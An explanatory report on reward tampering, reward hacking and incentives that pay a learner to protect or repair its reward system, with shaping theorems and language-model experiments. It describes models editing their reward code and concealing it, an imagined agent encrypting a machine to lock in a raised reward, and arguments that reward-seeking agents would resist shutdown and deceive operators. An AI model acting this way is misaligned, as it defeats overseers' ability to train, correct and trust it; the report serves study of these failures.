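# Rewarding an AI system for protecting and improving its own reward system

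## The reward system and the idea of paying for its upkeep

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score called the reward. It has produced programs that play Go and chess better than any person, and developers now use it to train large language models to write code, solve mathematical problems and carry out longer tasks as agents. The reward system that computes this score may be a program, a second model, a person, or some mixture of these. A learner can often score higher by exploiting or corrupting the reward system than by doing the task. Much of the research on this problem aims to find such exploits and close them off. A different response is to change the incentives so that a learner earns more by keeping the reward system working and helping to correct its errors than by exploiting it. This idea has no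 settled name, so this report uses *upkeep incentive* for any change to the rewards or the training rule that has this effect.

### Reinforcement learning in outline

A reinforcement learner, or agent, acts in steps. At each step the environment is in some state *s*, the agent takes an action *a*, and the environment moves to a new state *s′* with probability T(s′ | s, a). A reward function R assigns a number to each state. The agent's policy, π(a | s), gives the probability with which it takes each action in each state, and learning consists in adjusting the policy so that the total reward goes up. Since late reward usually counts for less than early reward, the total commonly takes the form of a discounted return,

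G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps later than the next one counts as 8.1. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

This formalism doesn't specify where R comes from. In a board game, the rules supply it. Most useful work has no such rules, and *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed learning the reward function from people. A user judges outcomes, a reward model learns from those judgements to predict what the user would approve of, and the agent trains on the reward model's scores while the user continues to give feedback. The proposal assumes that people can judge an outcome more easily than they can produce it. When a program can check the answer, as unit tests do for code, developers often use the program for scoring.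 A *grader* is any program, model or person that scores a learner's output during training.

There are therefore two reward functions. The implemented reward is what the machinery computes. The intended reward is what the designers would give if they could judge every outcome correctly, and nobody has written it down.

### The parts of the reward system, and an attack on each

The *reward system* is everything that produces the reward: the implemented reward function, the inputs it reads, the human feedback that updates it, and the signal that reaches the learner. Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, sorted attacks on it by target (function, feedback or input) and illustrated them with a toy world called rocks and diamonds. An agent moves around a small grid and can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds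 there but not rocks, so the reward at each step is the number of diamonds in the goal area minus the number of rocks.

To make the reward function open to attack, Everitt and Hutter placed it inside the grid. Two tiles hold two parameters, and the reward becomes

R = θ_diamond × (diamonds in goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in goal area).

At the start, θ_diamond is +1 and θ_rock is −1, which matches the user's wishes. Each parameter switches sign when the agent stands on its tile. An honest agent that delivers one diamond earns 1 per step. An agent that steps on the rock tile and then delivers a diamond and a rock earns 2 per step, although the user values the result at 0. Each further rock adds 1 to the reward and lowers the result's value to the user by 1.

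In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter tested agents in a variant of the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, where words on the grid spell out the rules and the agent can push them. Rocks outnumbered diamonds, and a standard reinforcement learner soon learned to push the reward word to change the rule and then collect rocks. It earned more reward than an agent that judged its plans by the rule currently in force, but it was much worse at collecting diamonds. Only a separate count of the diamonds could reveal this.

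Feedback can be manipulated even if nobody can alter the reward function. In another version of the grid, the agent does not initially know what the user wants. It can visit an expert, who reports the user's two parameters truthfully, or a fool, who always reports +1 for both. A naive reward model uses either report as if it were true. Suppose that one diamond and one rock are within reach, and that each true parameter is +1 or −1 with equal probability. An agent that asks the expert collects only what the user wants, which gives both the agent and the user an expected reward of ½ + ½ = 1 per step. An agent that asks the fool earns more, a certain 2 per step, because it collects both objects, but the user gets 0 on average.

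The agent can also tamper with the inputs to its reward function. Everitt and Hutter's example is a robot that glues a picture in front of its camera, so that the unaltered reward function receives an image of a finished task. The equivalent in the grid would be to make a rock register as a diamond. Lastly, the agent can tamper with the reward signal on its way to the learner. Everitt and Hutter group such cases with attacks on the function, and imagine an automated system administrator that notices a variable in a computer's memory whose value matches its own reward. It raises the variable far beyond the normal range, then encrypts the machine with a secret key so that nothing can lower it again.

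A causal diagram, which has an arrow from each quantity to whatever it directly affects, shows what these attacks have in common. The user wants the agent to get its reward through the paths that run from its actions through the rocks and diamonds. The attacks use other paths, which run through the parameter tiles or the feedback. In Everitt and Hutter's analysis, an agent has an incentive to tamper with a quantity when its actions can affect that quantity and the quantity affects its reward by some route other than informing the agent's later choices. Some upkeep incentives remove the unwanted path from the calculation the agent uses to choose its actions. Others leave the path in place and are meant to make it yield less reward than the task.

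### Hacking, tampering and wireheading

Reward hacking means getting high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Reward tampering is reward hacking by interfering with the reward system itself. A well-known agent in a boat-racing game circled the same checkpoints forever because this earned more reward than finishing the course. The agent was hacking but not tampering, since it exploited a faulty scoring rule without changing it. It would have been tampering if it had edited the score.

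Writers use these terms differently. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, used "reward hacking" for all such behaviour. Everitt and Hutter call the kind that leaves the reward system alone "reward gaming", and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists specification gaming, reward overoptimization and goal misgeneralization among the synonyms and closely related terms. The line between gaming and tampering is also less sharp than the definitions suggest. Amodei and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any mess and closes its eyes. They attribute this to the robot's imperfect view of the office, but closing its eyes also corrupts an input, so it could equally count as tampering under Everitt and Hutter's scheme.

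Protecting the reward system addresses tampering, but it would not have helped in the boat race. Even a perfectly protected scoring rule would have kept rewarding the boat for going in circles, so somebody had to notice the mistake and correct it.

The extreme form of tampering is called wireheading, after experiments in which rats could press a lever to stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains, and did so until they forgot to eat and sleep. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) describes a similar experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, summarised texts and graded its own work. When its grade set the reward, reward climbed to nearly 1.0 while accuracy stayed at about 0.05. With an outside grader, both were about 0.20. When the model graded itself but the grade did not affect reward, it was overconfident but showed no further inflation.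 The experiment gave the model control over its reward, so it did not test whether models would seek that control themselves.

### Locking the system away, or paying for its upkeep

The obvious defence is to secure the reward system against tampering. Amodei and colleagues suggest formally verifying critical parts of the system and using a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to separate the agent from its reward signal. Everitt and colleagues accept that isolating or encrypting a reward function is possible, but they do not expect this to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. They would rather change the agent's incentives. Securing the reward system can also keep designers from correcting its errors. Amodei and colleagues point out that designers who train a reward function in advance and then freeze it can no longer teach it.

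An upkeep incentive has two possible jobs. It can protect the reward system, meaning keep it working, or it can improve it, meaning bring the implemented reward closer to the intended one. In the simplest case it is a payment U on top of the ordinary return, and it does its work if

G(honest) + U(honest) > G(exploit) + U(exploit).

In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, tampering raised the reward from 1 to 2 per step. Ignoring discounting and the time the agent spends walking, a penalty for stepping on the rock tile must exceed 10 to deter tampering in a ten-step episode and 100 in a hundred-step one. The designer must therefore know roughly how much reward an exploit could add, which is hard to estimate for an exploit nobody has found yet.

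Setting the penalty extremely high, to be safe, creates another problem. In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, Holtman (2020) considered an agent that runs a car factory and could dig up a sensor cable to inject false production figures. He capped the reward that the sensor could yield and made the penalty large enough to cancel that maximum. He argued that if the penalty were huge instead of moderate, a sufficiently capable agent would divert all its resources from building cars to defending its reward machinery against natural disasters and human attackers.

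The idea is also circular, because the reward for protecting the reward system comes from that same system. An agent that can rewrite its reward function can presumably also change the penalty for tampering with it. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues proposed an answer for agents that plan ahead with a model of the world. The designers lose control of the agent's reward once it has replaced its reward function, but they can still give it negative reward earlier, when it plans the replacement.

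That passage anticipates the idea, but the earliest explicit proposal for its protecting half, using reward to get an agent to protect its reward system, appears to be Everitt and Hutter's from August 2019. They noticed that an agent which ignores the consequences of a changed reward function would walk across the parameter tiles if the shortest route led that way, and they suggested assigning negative reward to those tiles. They said it was an important open question, best answered by experiment, whether anyone can specify such a reward robustly in a more complex and open-ended environment.

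The idea of rewarding a system for improving its reward system has other origins. One is work on corrigibility, the property of not resisting correction or shutdown by the people responsible for a system. A strong form of it, which Everitt and Hutter adapted from Soares and co-authors (2015), includes an incentive to maintain the user's ability to make corrections, for instance by repairing a broken communication channel. Another, much more recent, is the proposal to give models reward for reporting faulty tasks and graders. These ideas seem to have arisen separately, but they share a weakness that Amodei and colleagues illustrated with a cleaning robot, which may make messes in order to clean them if it is rewarded for cleaning up. Similarly, a learner rewarded for repairing its reward system has a motive to break it first. Anyone proposing one of these mechanisms has to show that it can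 be specified without creating such a motive.

### Two meanings of "maximises reward"

The agent described so far compares courses of action by the reward they would bring. An idealised agent does this by definition, and Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that tampering with its reward is the rational choice for such an agent. A simple learner may only associate reward with actions that please people, but one that understands its situation knows that the reward is stored in a memory location it could overwrite. If it maximises reward from now until the end of time, its best plan also includes making sure that nobody undoes the change or switches the computer off. On this view, the possibility of tampering later gives the agent a reason to preserve itself and deceive its operators now.

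Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, denied that training on reward generally produces agents of this sort. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. In the policy-gradient methods he has in mind, reward is a number that strengthens the computations that led to it, which makes certain actions more likely in similar situations. When a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts trash in a bin, the reward strengthens the computations for recognising trash and carrying it to the bin. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no evident motive to seize it, since thoughts about the button played no part in the behaviour that earned the reward. It even has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would make it care about buttons, and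 then less trash would reach the bin.

Turner rejects the natural objection that training selects for high reward and so must select for agents that seek it. Turner argues that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that care about it above all, and that selection for reward selects just as strongly for everything that reliably accompanies reward in training, such as finishing the task.

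Turner's claim has limits, several of which he states himself. In a later note, he restricts the essay to policy-gradient training without a learned model of the world. He grants that AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward by definition, would seize control of its reward, though he thinks this has little practical relevance. He also grants that a robot which hits the button by chance early in training would learn to hit it again, and he advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee the effect. Grid-world learners explore almost everything, so the one that pushed the reward word in Everitt, Kumar and Hutter's experiment may have learned to do so from such an accident alone. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* records a broader objection from the writer Gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a wide range of reinforcement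 learning algorithms. Turner had also not yet analysed language models, which weaken his case because, unlike his trash robot, they have been trained on a lot of text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they already have thoughts about reward that it can strengthen.

Several arguments for upkeep incentives hold only for agents that plan for reward or have reached an optimal policy. These include the theorem that certain bonuses leave the best policy unchanged, the claim that an agent will guard its current reward function, and the analyses of agents that resist correction or steer what they learn about people's wishes. Rewarding a model for reporting a broken grader can work even if reward has shaped the model but it neither plans for reward nor has an optimal policy, provided it sometimes files such reports during training and the reward makes them more frequent. Training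 the grader alongside the learner does not require a planner either.

### Tampering and hacking in trained language models

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) was the first experiment to test whether a language model that learned milder forms of cheating would also tamper with its reward. The researchers built a series of training environments in which the available cheat became steadily more serious. In the earliest, the model could earn reward by echoing a user's political views, and in a later one it could do so by altering a checklist so that unfinished tasks looked finished. Finally, they gave the model access to a version of its own training code, including the part that computed its reward, but did not train it in this setting.

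The model modified its own reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also hid what it had done. A model that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful, without the sequence of cheats, made no attempt in 100,000 trials. Adding the company's usual harmlessness training did not significantly change the rate. Training away the flattery reduced it substantially, but not to zero. The conditions made tampering more likely, since the training deliberately rewarded dishonesty, the researchers told the model that it was in training, and the model had a hidden scratchpad for planning. Both camps can cite the result, because tampering emerged without direct training, but the model passed up the chance to raise its reward in more than 99.8 per cent of trials.

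Later work moved from staged tampering to ordinary hacking in coding tasks. In 2025 Anthropic trained models in its production coding environments. According to *Some natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, models that learned to hack there also misbehaved on unrelated evaluations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists sabotage and cooperation with malicious actors among the effects. It also lists three countermeasures that worked: preventing the hacking, more varied safety training, and "inoculation prompting", which roughly means telling the model during training that the hack is acceptable, so that it does not learn to see itself as a cheat.

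It is still unclear how general the effect is. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, reproduced the pipeline with open models and consistently found reward hacking, but only some of the wider misalignment. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* found that hacking learned through reinforcement learning alone did not bring the severe effects. Hacking itself can also be hard to induce. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many attempts to do so by reinforcement learning in models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks.

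Small gridworlds have returned as a test for language models. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) rewrote a standard set of safety gridworlds as text and compared the reward the agent sees with a hidden score for what the designers wanted. In a tomato-watering task, where an agent can raise its visible reward by corrupting its own observations, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 on the visible reward and 3.41 on the hidden score. The prompts did not tell the models what the task was, which may explain some of the shortfall in these tests. When one model was told the goal of a boat-race task, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, still well below the maximum of about 45.

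Training smaller models directly on the visible reward widened the gap between visible and hidden scores. The models were competent enough from the start to find an exploit that earned reward, and they settled on it before they had found the safe strategy. Prompts that encouraged exploration did not fix this. An upkeep incentive faces the same problem, because a bonus for honest behaviour can't reinforce that behaviour once the model has stopped trying anything but the exploit.

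## Adding a bonus for an intact reward system

The simplest upkeep incentive is a bonus added to the task reward for as long as the reward system stays intact. Designers have long used bonuses in reinforcement learning to guide a learner that would otherwise try things at random for a long time before getting any reward. This practice, known as reward shaping, can go wrong in a well-understood way, and a theorem from 1999 shows how to avoid this. But the theorem also implies that a bonus of the safe kind can't deter tampering.

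### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. At first the agent received a bonus for heading towards the goal and no penalty for heading away. According to their account, quoted in Klassen's lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. On each lap it collected the bonus while heading towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

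Klassen reduces the problem to a row of positions with the goal at one end. Each move subtracts 1 from the reward, and reaching the goal adds 100. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move toward the goal, that move earns a net 2. A move forward and a move back then earn 2 − 1 = 1. There is no discounting, so an agent that shuttles back and forth forever collects more than one that finishes. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, describes a robot footballer that receives a bonus for getting the ball. The robot "vibrates" against the ball and never tries to score. Farming a bonus means collecting it repeatedly like this without getting on with the task.

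### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this sort to the form of the bonus. In the form they recommend, the designer first attaches a score Φ(s), called the potential, to every state. The bonus for moving from state *s* to state *s′* is then

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Moving to a state with a higher potential earns a bonus, and moving back incurs a penalty. In Klassen's row of positions, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 give a bonus of 3 for each move forward and a penalty of 3 for each move back. Moving forward and back now reduces the total reward by 2, the same as with no bonus.

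The general proof consists of adding up the bonuses. Over T steps, with the usual discounting, they come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against −γΦ(s₁) in the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on, until only the first and last potentials remain. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) point out in *Calculus on MDPs* that the last one also vanishes if the agent continues forever, γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. That leaves −Φ(s₀). The agent does not choose its starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the best policy remains the best. This holds for any transition probabilities.

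Klassen states it in terms of individual actions. Shaping lowers the value of every action available in state *s* by the same number, Φ(s), so their order doesn't change. This is true whichever policy the agent follows afterwards, so shaping preserves near-optimal policies as well as optimal ones.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that a bonus of any other form may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer can assume something more about the task. The original converse allowed the environment to behave in any way. Jenner and colleagues proved it for designers who know that certain moves are impossible, provided that the remaining possibilities include "distinguishing actions". This means that wherever two different next states can follow from a state, different actions can lead to them. The choice between tampering with the reward system and leaving it alone is a distinction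 of this kind.

The converse implies that a designer who doesn't know the task cannot safely add a bonus of any other form. Some other bonuses are still harmless in a particular task, such as one too small to affect any decision. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the changes to a reward function that preserve the optimal policies of a given task, and these go beyond potential-based shaping.

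### Why a potential-based bonus cannot deter tampering

An agent cannot farm a potential-based bonus for keeping its reward system intact, because leaving a state and returning to it earns nothing extra. But if tampering is the best policy without the bonus, it is still the best policy with it. Any other bonus can change the best policy, as the designer wants, but may also change it in unwanted ways.

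An invented example, whose numbers are reused in the cases below, shows how the cancellation works. Let γ = 0.9, so that a constant reward forever is worth ten times its amount per step. Honest work gives a reward of 1 per step and a tampered signal gives 10, so honest work is worth 10 in total and tampering is worth 100. Tampering takes effect immediately and has no penalty of its own. The designer then assigns a potential of 100 to every state in which the reward system is intact, and 0 to every other state. An agent that tampers now receives an immediate penalty of 100. An agent that leaves the system alone receives 0.9 × 100 − 100 = −10 at every step, which also adds up to −100 after discounting. Honest work is now worth −90 and tampering 0, so tampering is still worth 90 more.

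The same bonus gives no net reward for repairs. If the reward system has broken by itself, repairing it earns 0.9 × 100 = 90 at once, but the charge of 10 per step resumes from the next step. Discounted to the moment of the repair, those charges add up to −90, so the total is zero.

The theorem compares finished policies, but a bonus can also affect which policy a learner finds. Parr explains that potential-based shaping is equivalent to giving the learner Φ as its initial estimate of each state's value. With a potential of 100 on intact states, the learner would initially estimate that tampering loses something valuable, and might try other things first. Experience gradually corrects this estimate. If the learner stops exploring before that happens, the bonus has protected the reward system in practice, but this isn't guaranteed. Parr also warns that a badly chosen potential can slow learning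 and waste exploration.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) compared potential-based bonuses with ordinary reward shaping on a humanoid robot and found only marginal gains in learning speed. The potential-based bonuses were much less sensitive to how the designer scaled them. This fits the theory, since changing the size of a bonus that cancels out should not change the best behaviour. It also means that a designer can't turn such a bonus into a deterrent by making it bigger.

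The cancellation is incomplete if an episode stops after N steps, because the term γᴺΦ(s_N) remains. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) showed that this term can change the best policy. In its example, the agent chooses between two final states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. After shaping, the first is worth 1000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the first whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends.

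A designer who wanted to deter tampering could leave the last potential in place as a one-time bonus for finishing with the reward system intact. In a ten-step episode with the invented numbers, tampering throughout gains about 59 over honest work, and a final potential of about 170 would outweigh this. But since only the last state counts, the agent could tamper for nine steps and restore the system on the tenth. It would gain about 55 and still receive the bonus.

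### Paying for every intact step

Suppose the designer no longer tries to leave the best policy unchanged and adds a bonus *b* for each step on which the reward system is intact. Honest work is then worth 10 × (1 + b), while tampering is still worth 100. The bonus deters tampering only if *b* is greater than 9, the extra reward per step from tampering.

The bonus must also reach the learner through a channel that the agent can't alter. If the bonus is part of the same signal as the rest of the reward, an agent that tampers can set the whole signal to its maximum, and honest work can at best equal that. Suppose the maximum is 10 and the bonus is 9. An honest agent whose work is perfect gets 1 for the work plus the bonus, which is the same 10 it would get by tampering, so it has no reason to prefer either. If its work is less than perfect, earning 0.8 for example, its total is 9.8 and it would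 get more by tampering.

One reason to use a channel that the agent can't reach for the bonus, rather than for the task reward, is that the bonus may be much simpler to compute. A protected computer could check that nobody has altered a reward program by comparing the current version with a stored copy. Judging whether an essay is good requires a large reward model with many inputs, and protecting all of it is much harder. But the comparison would miss an attack on the inputs, such as Everitt and Hutter's example of a picture glued in front of a camera. An integrity check deters only the tampering that it can detect, and an agent that can evade it can tamper and still receive the bonus.

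More elaborate checks would probably use a trained model, where the original theorem helps less. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) discuss this problem for intrinsic motivation, a family of bonuses that encourage a learner to explore, for instance by rewarding novelty. These bonuses are often complex functions that change during training, and they can inadvertently alter which policies are optimal. Forbes and colleagues extend potential-based shaping to these bonuses. An upkeep bonus converted in this way would become safe to add, but it would no longer work as a deterrent, for the same reason as before.

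An agent that never tampers receives the same bonus at every step. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, shows that adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged if all the courses of action open to the agent last equally long. Under that condition, the bonus favours no honest policy over another. The condition fails in the many tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal. Suppose *b* is 10 and the agent receives a final reward of 50 for finishing a job. Finishing immediately yields 60 and ends the bonuses, while putting it off forever yields 10 a step, which is worth 100 after discounting. The agent would leave the reward system untouched and never finish the job. Episodes of fixed length would remove this motive, as would continuing the bonus after the job is done.

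The designer still has to choose the size of *b* without knowing how much reward an undiscovered exploit would yield. Experience with ordinary rewards suggests this is difficult. Knox describes a review of published reward functions for self-driving cars, in which seven of the nine that allowed the comparison ranked driving halfway and crashing above staying parked. In his simplified version, the car earns 1 for each of four stretches of progress and loses only 1 for the crash. Thirteen of the 19 papers in the review shaped their rewards. The reviewers examined eight of these in full and found that none used a recognised method for making shaping safe, and only one acknowledged that shaping could have adverse effects.

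Besides using potentials, one recognised method is to reduce the extra reward gradually during training. This suits a bonus meant to teach, because the learner keeps what it has learned. It suits an upkeep bonus less well, because an agent that plans for reward would regain its old motive to tamper once the bonus was gone. If Turner is right that reward mostly strengthens habits, the habit of leaving the reward system alone might survive, but the shaping theorems don't cover habits.

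### Paying for repairs

A bonus for steps in which the reward system is intact does not help correct a reward rule that was wrong from the start, like the one in the boat race. To get such errors corrected, the designer would have to reward the corrections, but an agent that can bring back an error can then correct it again for another reward.

Suppose that the agent receives *c* for each repair. Breaking the system costs nothing, and for now let a broken system simply stop paying, so that neither the step on which the agent breaks it nor the step on which it repairs it earns any task reward. An agent that alternates between the two receives 0, *c*, 0, *c* and so on, which is worth

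0.9c / (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 4.74c.

Honest work is worth 10, so breaking and repairing becomes the better policy once *c* exceeds about 2.1. For an honest reward of *w* per step, the threshold is w(1 + γ)/γ. It approaches 2w as γ approaches 1, since each cycle takes two steps that the agent could have spent working.

A designer could keep the bonus for each repair below the threshold, but it would then be too small for the faults that matter most. If a fault only cuts off the reward, the agent already has a reason to repair it, because repair restores the reward. If a fault inflates the reward to 10 a step, leaving it alone is worth 100. Repairing it takes one step, after which honest work is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so *c* has to exceed 91 before repair is worthwhile. That is more than forty times the bonus at which the agent would start breaking the system to collect it, so with these numbers, no bonus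 for each repair can get inflating faults fixed without also encouraging sabotage.

The designer could instead penalize the agent whenever the reward system breaks. If the penalty exactly matches the reward for a repair, the result is potential-based shaping, and the incentive from the bonus disappears. If the penalty applies only to faults the agent caused, the agent still gains from genuine repairs but not from staged ones. However, someone has to find out who caused each fault. Rewarding the repair of each distinct fault only once doesn't solve the problem, because the agent can create new faults.

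A bonus per intact step avoids the problem for faults that the integrity check can detect. If *b* were above about 10.1, an agent that found the inflated signal would repair it without a separate reward for the repair, and it would lose reward by breaking the system again. No such check exists for a reward function that was wrong when its designers wrote it. The designer then has to reward the agent for finding or correcting the error, and the agent might earn that reward by reporting a fault that does not exist, without having to cause one.

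### Bounding the reward in language-model training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model trained on people's preferences scores a language model's answers. In this setting, "reward shaping" is used more loosely to mean any transformation of the score before the language model receives it. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested several such transformations in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* and proposed their own, Preference As Reward.

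Their method compares the score *r* of the model's answer with the score r_ref of a reference answer to the same prompt, which comes from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The reward is

σ(r − r_ref), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ),

averaged over several reference answers if there are more than one. The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Here the result can be read as the probability, according to the reward model, that a person would prefer the new answer to the reference. An answer that scores the same as the reference earns 0.5, one that scores 3 points higher earns 0.95, and one that scores 6 points higher earns 0.998. The first three points of improvement therefore bring ten times as much reward as the next three. This follows two principles that Fu and colleagues drew from their experiments: the reward should have an upper limit, and it should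 rise quickly at first and then level off.

They trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and had a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, compare its answers with those it gave before this training. With the raw score as the reward, the score kept rising while the answers got much worse. The trained model replied to a request for presentation slides on chip design with ornate nonsense about cosmic threads and celestial gardens. Its win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, corrected for answer length, was 0.1 per cent after one pass through the training data. With Preference As Reward, it was 70.8 per cent. The closest competitor, which rescales the reward by its running minimum and maximum, reached 67.0 per cent. In the summary, they claim a lead of at least five percentage points over competing methods, but the lead in this table is 3.8 points,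 or 4.4 without the length correction.

The method's advantage was that it kept the model from getting worse. When Fu and colleagues compared the best version of each model from any point in training, the raw score achieved 70.5 per cent and Preference As Reward 69.4. The bounded reward held up over a second pass through the data, while its two closest rivals did not, which gives developers more time to stop training before the model deteriorates. Fu and colleagues say that hacking is still unavoidable if training goes on long enough. They saw no hacking with GRPO, an algorithm that works without a critic, the auxiliary network that PPO uses to predict future reward. They suggest that the collapse under PPO may be partly due to large rewards destabilizing the critic, and not only to flaws in the reward model.

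Under Preference As Reward, an answer that gets a higher score by exploiting a flaw in the reward model still earns more than one that doesn't, because the sigmoid always rises. But the extra reward shrinks as the sigmoid levels off. PPO training also includes a small penalty for drifting away from the original model, so at that point a further gain in score is less likely to be worth the drift. The method isn't potential-based shaping, and it doesn't reward the learner for leaving the reward model alone or for pointing out its mistakes.

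A limit on the reward could nevertheless make an upkeep bonus easier to set. In the invented example, suppose the reference score is 0 and both rewards pass through the sigmoid. Honest work then earns 0.73 a step, and tampering earns just under 1, however high the raw signal goes. A bonus of 0.27 per intact step would outweigh any exploit of the raw signal, including exploits that nobody has found yet. Without the limit, the bonus had to exceed 9, and the designer had to know how much reward tampering gave. Holtman's cap on the factory sensor served the same purpose. This approach fails if the agent can alter the sigmoid's output, because it can then set the reward to any value.

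## Why an agent that judges by its present reward protects it

A bonus for upkeep has to outweigh whatever the agent gains by tampering. Alternatively, the agent can judge every future with the reward function it holds now, even a future in which that function has changed. Tampering then yields nothing by the agent's own evaluation, so no bonus is needed to offset it. This is called current-reward optimisation. Researchers first worked it out for idealised planning agents, and a method from 2026 extends it to ordinary learners.

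### Scoring a changed future with the present function

A planning agent first predicts what will follow from each course of action, including what will happen to its own reward function. It then scores the prediction. Write R₀ for the reward function it holds now, R₁ for the one it will hold at the next step, and so on. An ordinary agent maximises the expected value of

R₁(s₁) + γR₂(s₂) + γ²R₃(s₃) + …

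while a current-reward agent maximises

R₀(s₁) + γR₀(s₂) + γ²R₀(s₃) + …

Both agents can foresee that their reward function will change and that they will then behave differently. They differ only in how they score the result.

In the previous section's invented example, honest work earns 1 per step, a tampered signal reads 10 per step whatever the agent does, and γ is 0.9. We can therefore assume that the agent stops working once it has tampered. An ordinary agent values tampering at 100 and honest work at 10. A current-reward agent also predicts a signal of 10 per step after tampering, but R₀ gives nothing for an idle step, so it values tampering at 0 and honest work at 10. It would still value tampering at 0 if the tampered signal read 1,000, so the designer doesn't need to estimate how much an undiscovered exploit could yield.

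The same calculation gives the agent a reason to protect its reward function. Suppose a hardware fault will corrupt the function at the end of this step with probability p, after which the agent would stop working. The agent can prevent this by spending the step on a repair, which earns nothing. It expects 1 + 9(1 − p) if it carries on working and 9 if it makes the repair, so the repair is better when p exceeds 1/9, or about 11 per cent. The agent's motive comes entirely from the value of the later work that an intact function would lead to, so it would accept the corruption in exchange for a one-time gain worth more than 9 by its present function.

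### From the delusion box to a proof

Everitt and Hutter credit the idea to Schmidhuber, who designed a theoretical agent called the Gödel machine that can rewrite any part of its own code. He proposed that it evaluate simulated futures with its current reward function. In 2008 Omohundro argued informally that any sufficiently intelligent system would try to preserve its goals, because a future self with the same goals is more likely to achieve them.

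Orseau and Ring showed that an agent without this safeguard can end up faking its own observations. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) summarises their argument. Suppose a "delusion box" would let an agent alter its observations before it receives them. Let P be the agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists, and let r be the average reward it can earn honestly, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least P, since a working box delivers the maximum reward. Not using it is worth at most rP + (1 − P). The box is therefore the better choice once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is two thirds if r is 0.5. An agent that explores can become almost certain that the box exists, and will then use it. Orseau and Ring reached the same conclusion for agents that pursue a fixed goal and for agents rewarded for predicting their next observation. Only an agent that seeks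 knowledge, for which a faked observation is worthless, did not consistently choose the box.

Hibbard's remedy is to define utility, the quantity the agent maximises, over the world rather than over the agent's observations. The agent infers the most probable model of its environment from everything it has done and observed, then computes utility from the state of that model. Hibbard compares this to his confidence that his dogs are resting in the kitchen, although he can't see or hear them. Watching a film shows him false events but doesn't change his beliefs about the dogs, so he can't make himself think they are happier by watching one. However, the designers must write the utility function before the agent has learned the model. They have to describe the things they care about, for instance a person by name, address and photographs, and hope that the description matches something in the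 model. Hibbard supported the remedy with two simple examples but no general proof.

He also proved that an agent able to modify its own utility function has an optimal policy that leaves that function unchanged. This doesn't rule out other optimal policies that modify it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, proved that for one kind of agent, all optimal policies are essentially non-modifying. In their model, each action combines a move in the world with a choice of the utility function for the next step. The agent can thus rewrite its goals at any time, which deliberately overstates what a real agent could do.

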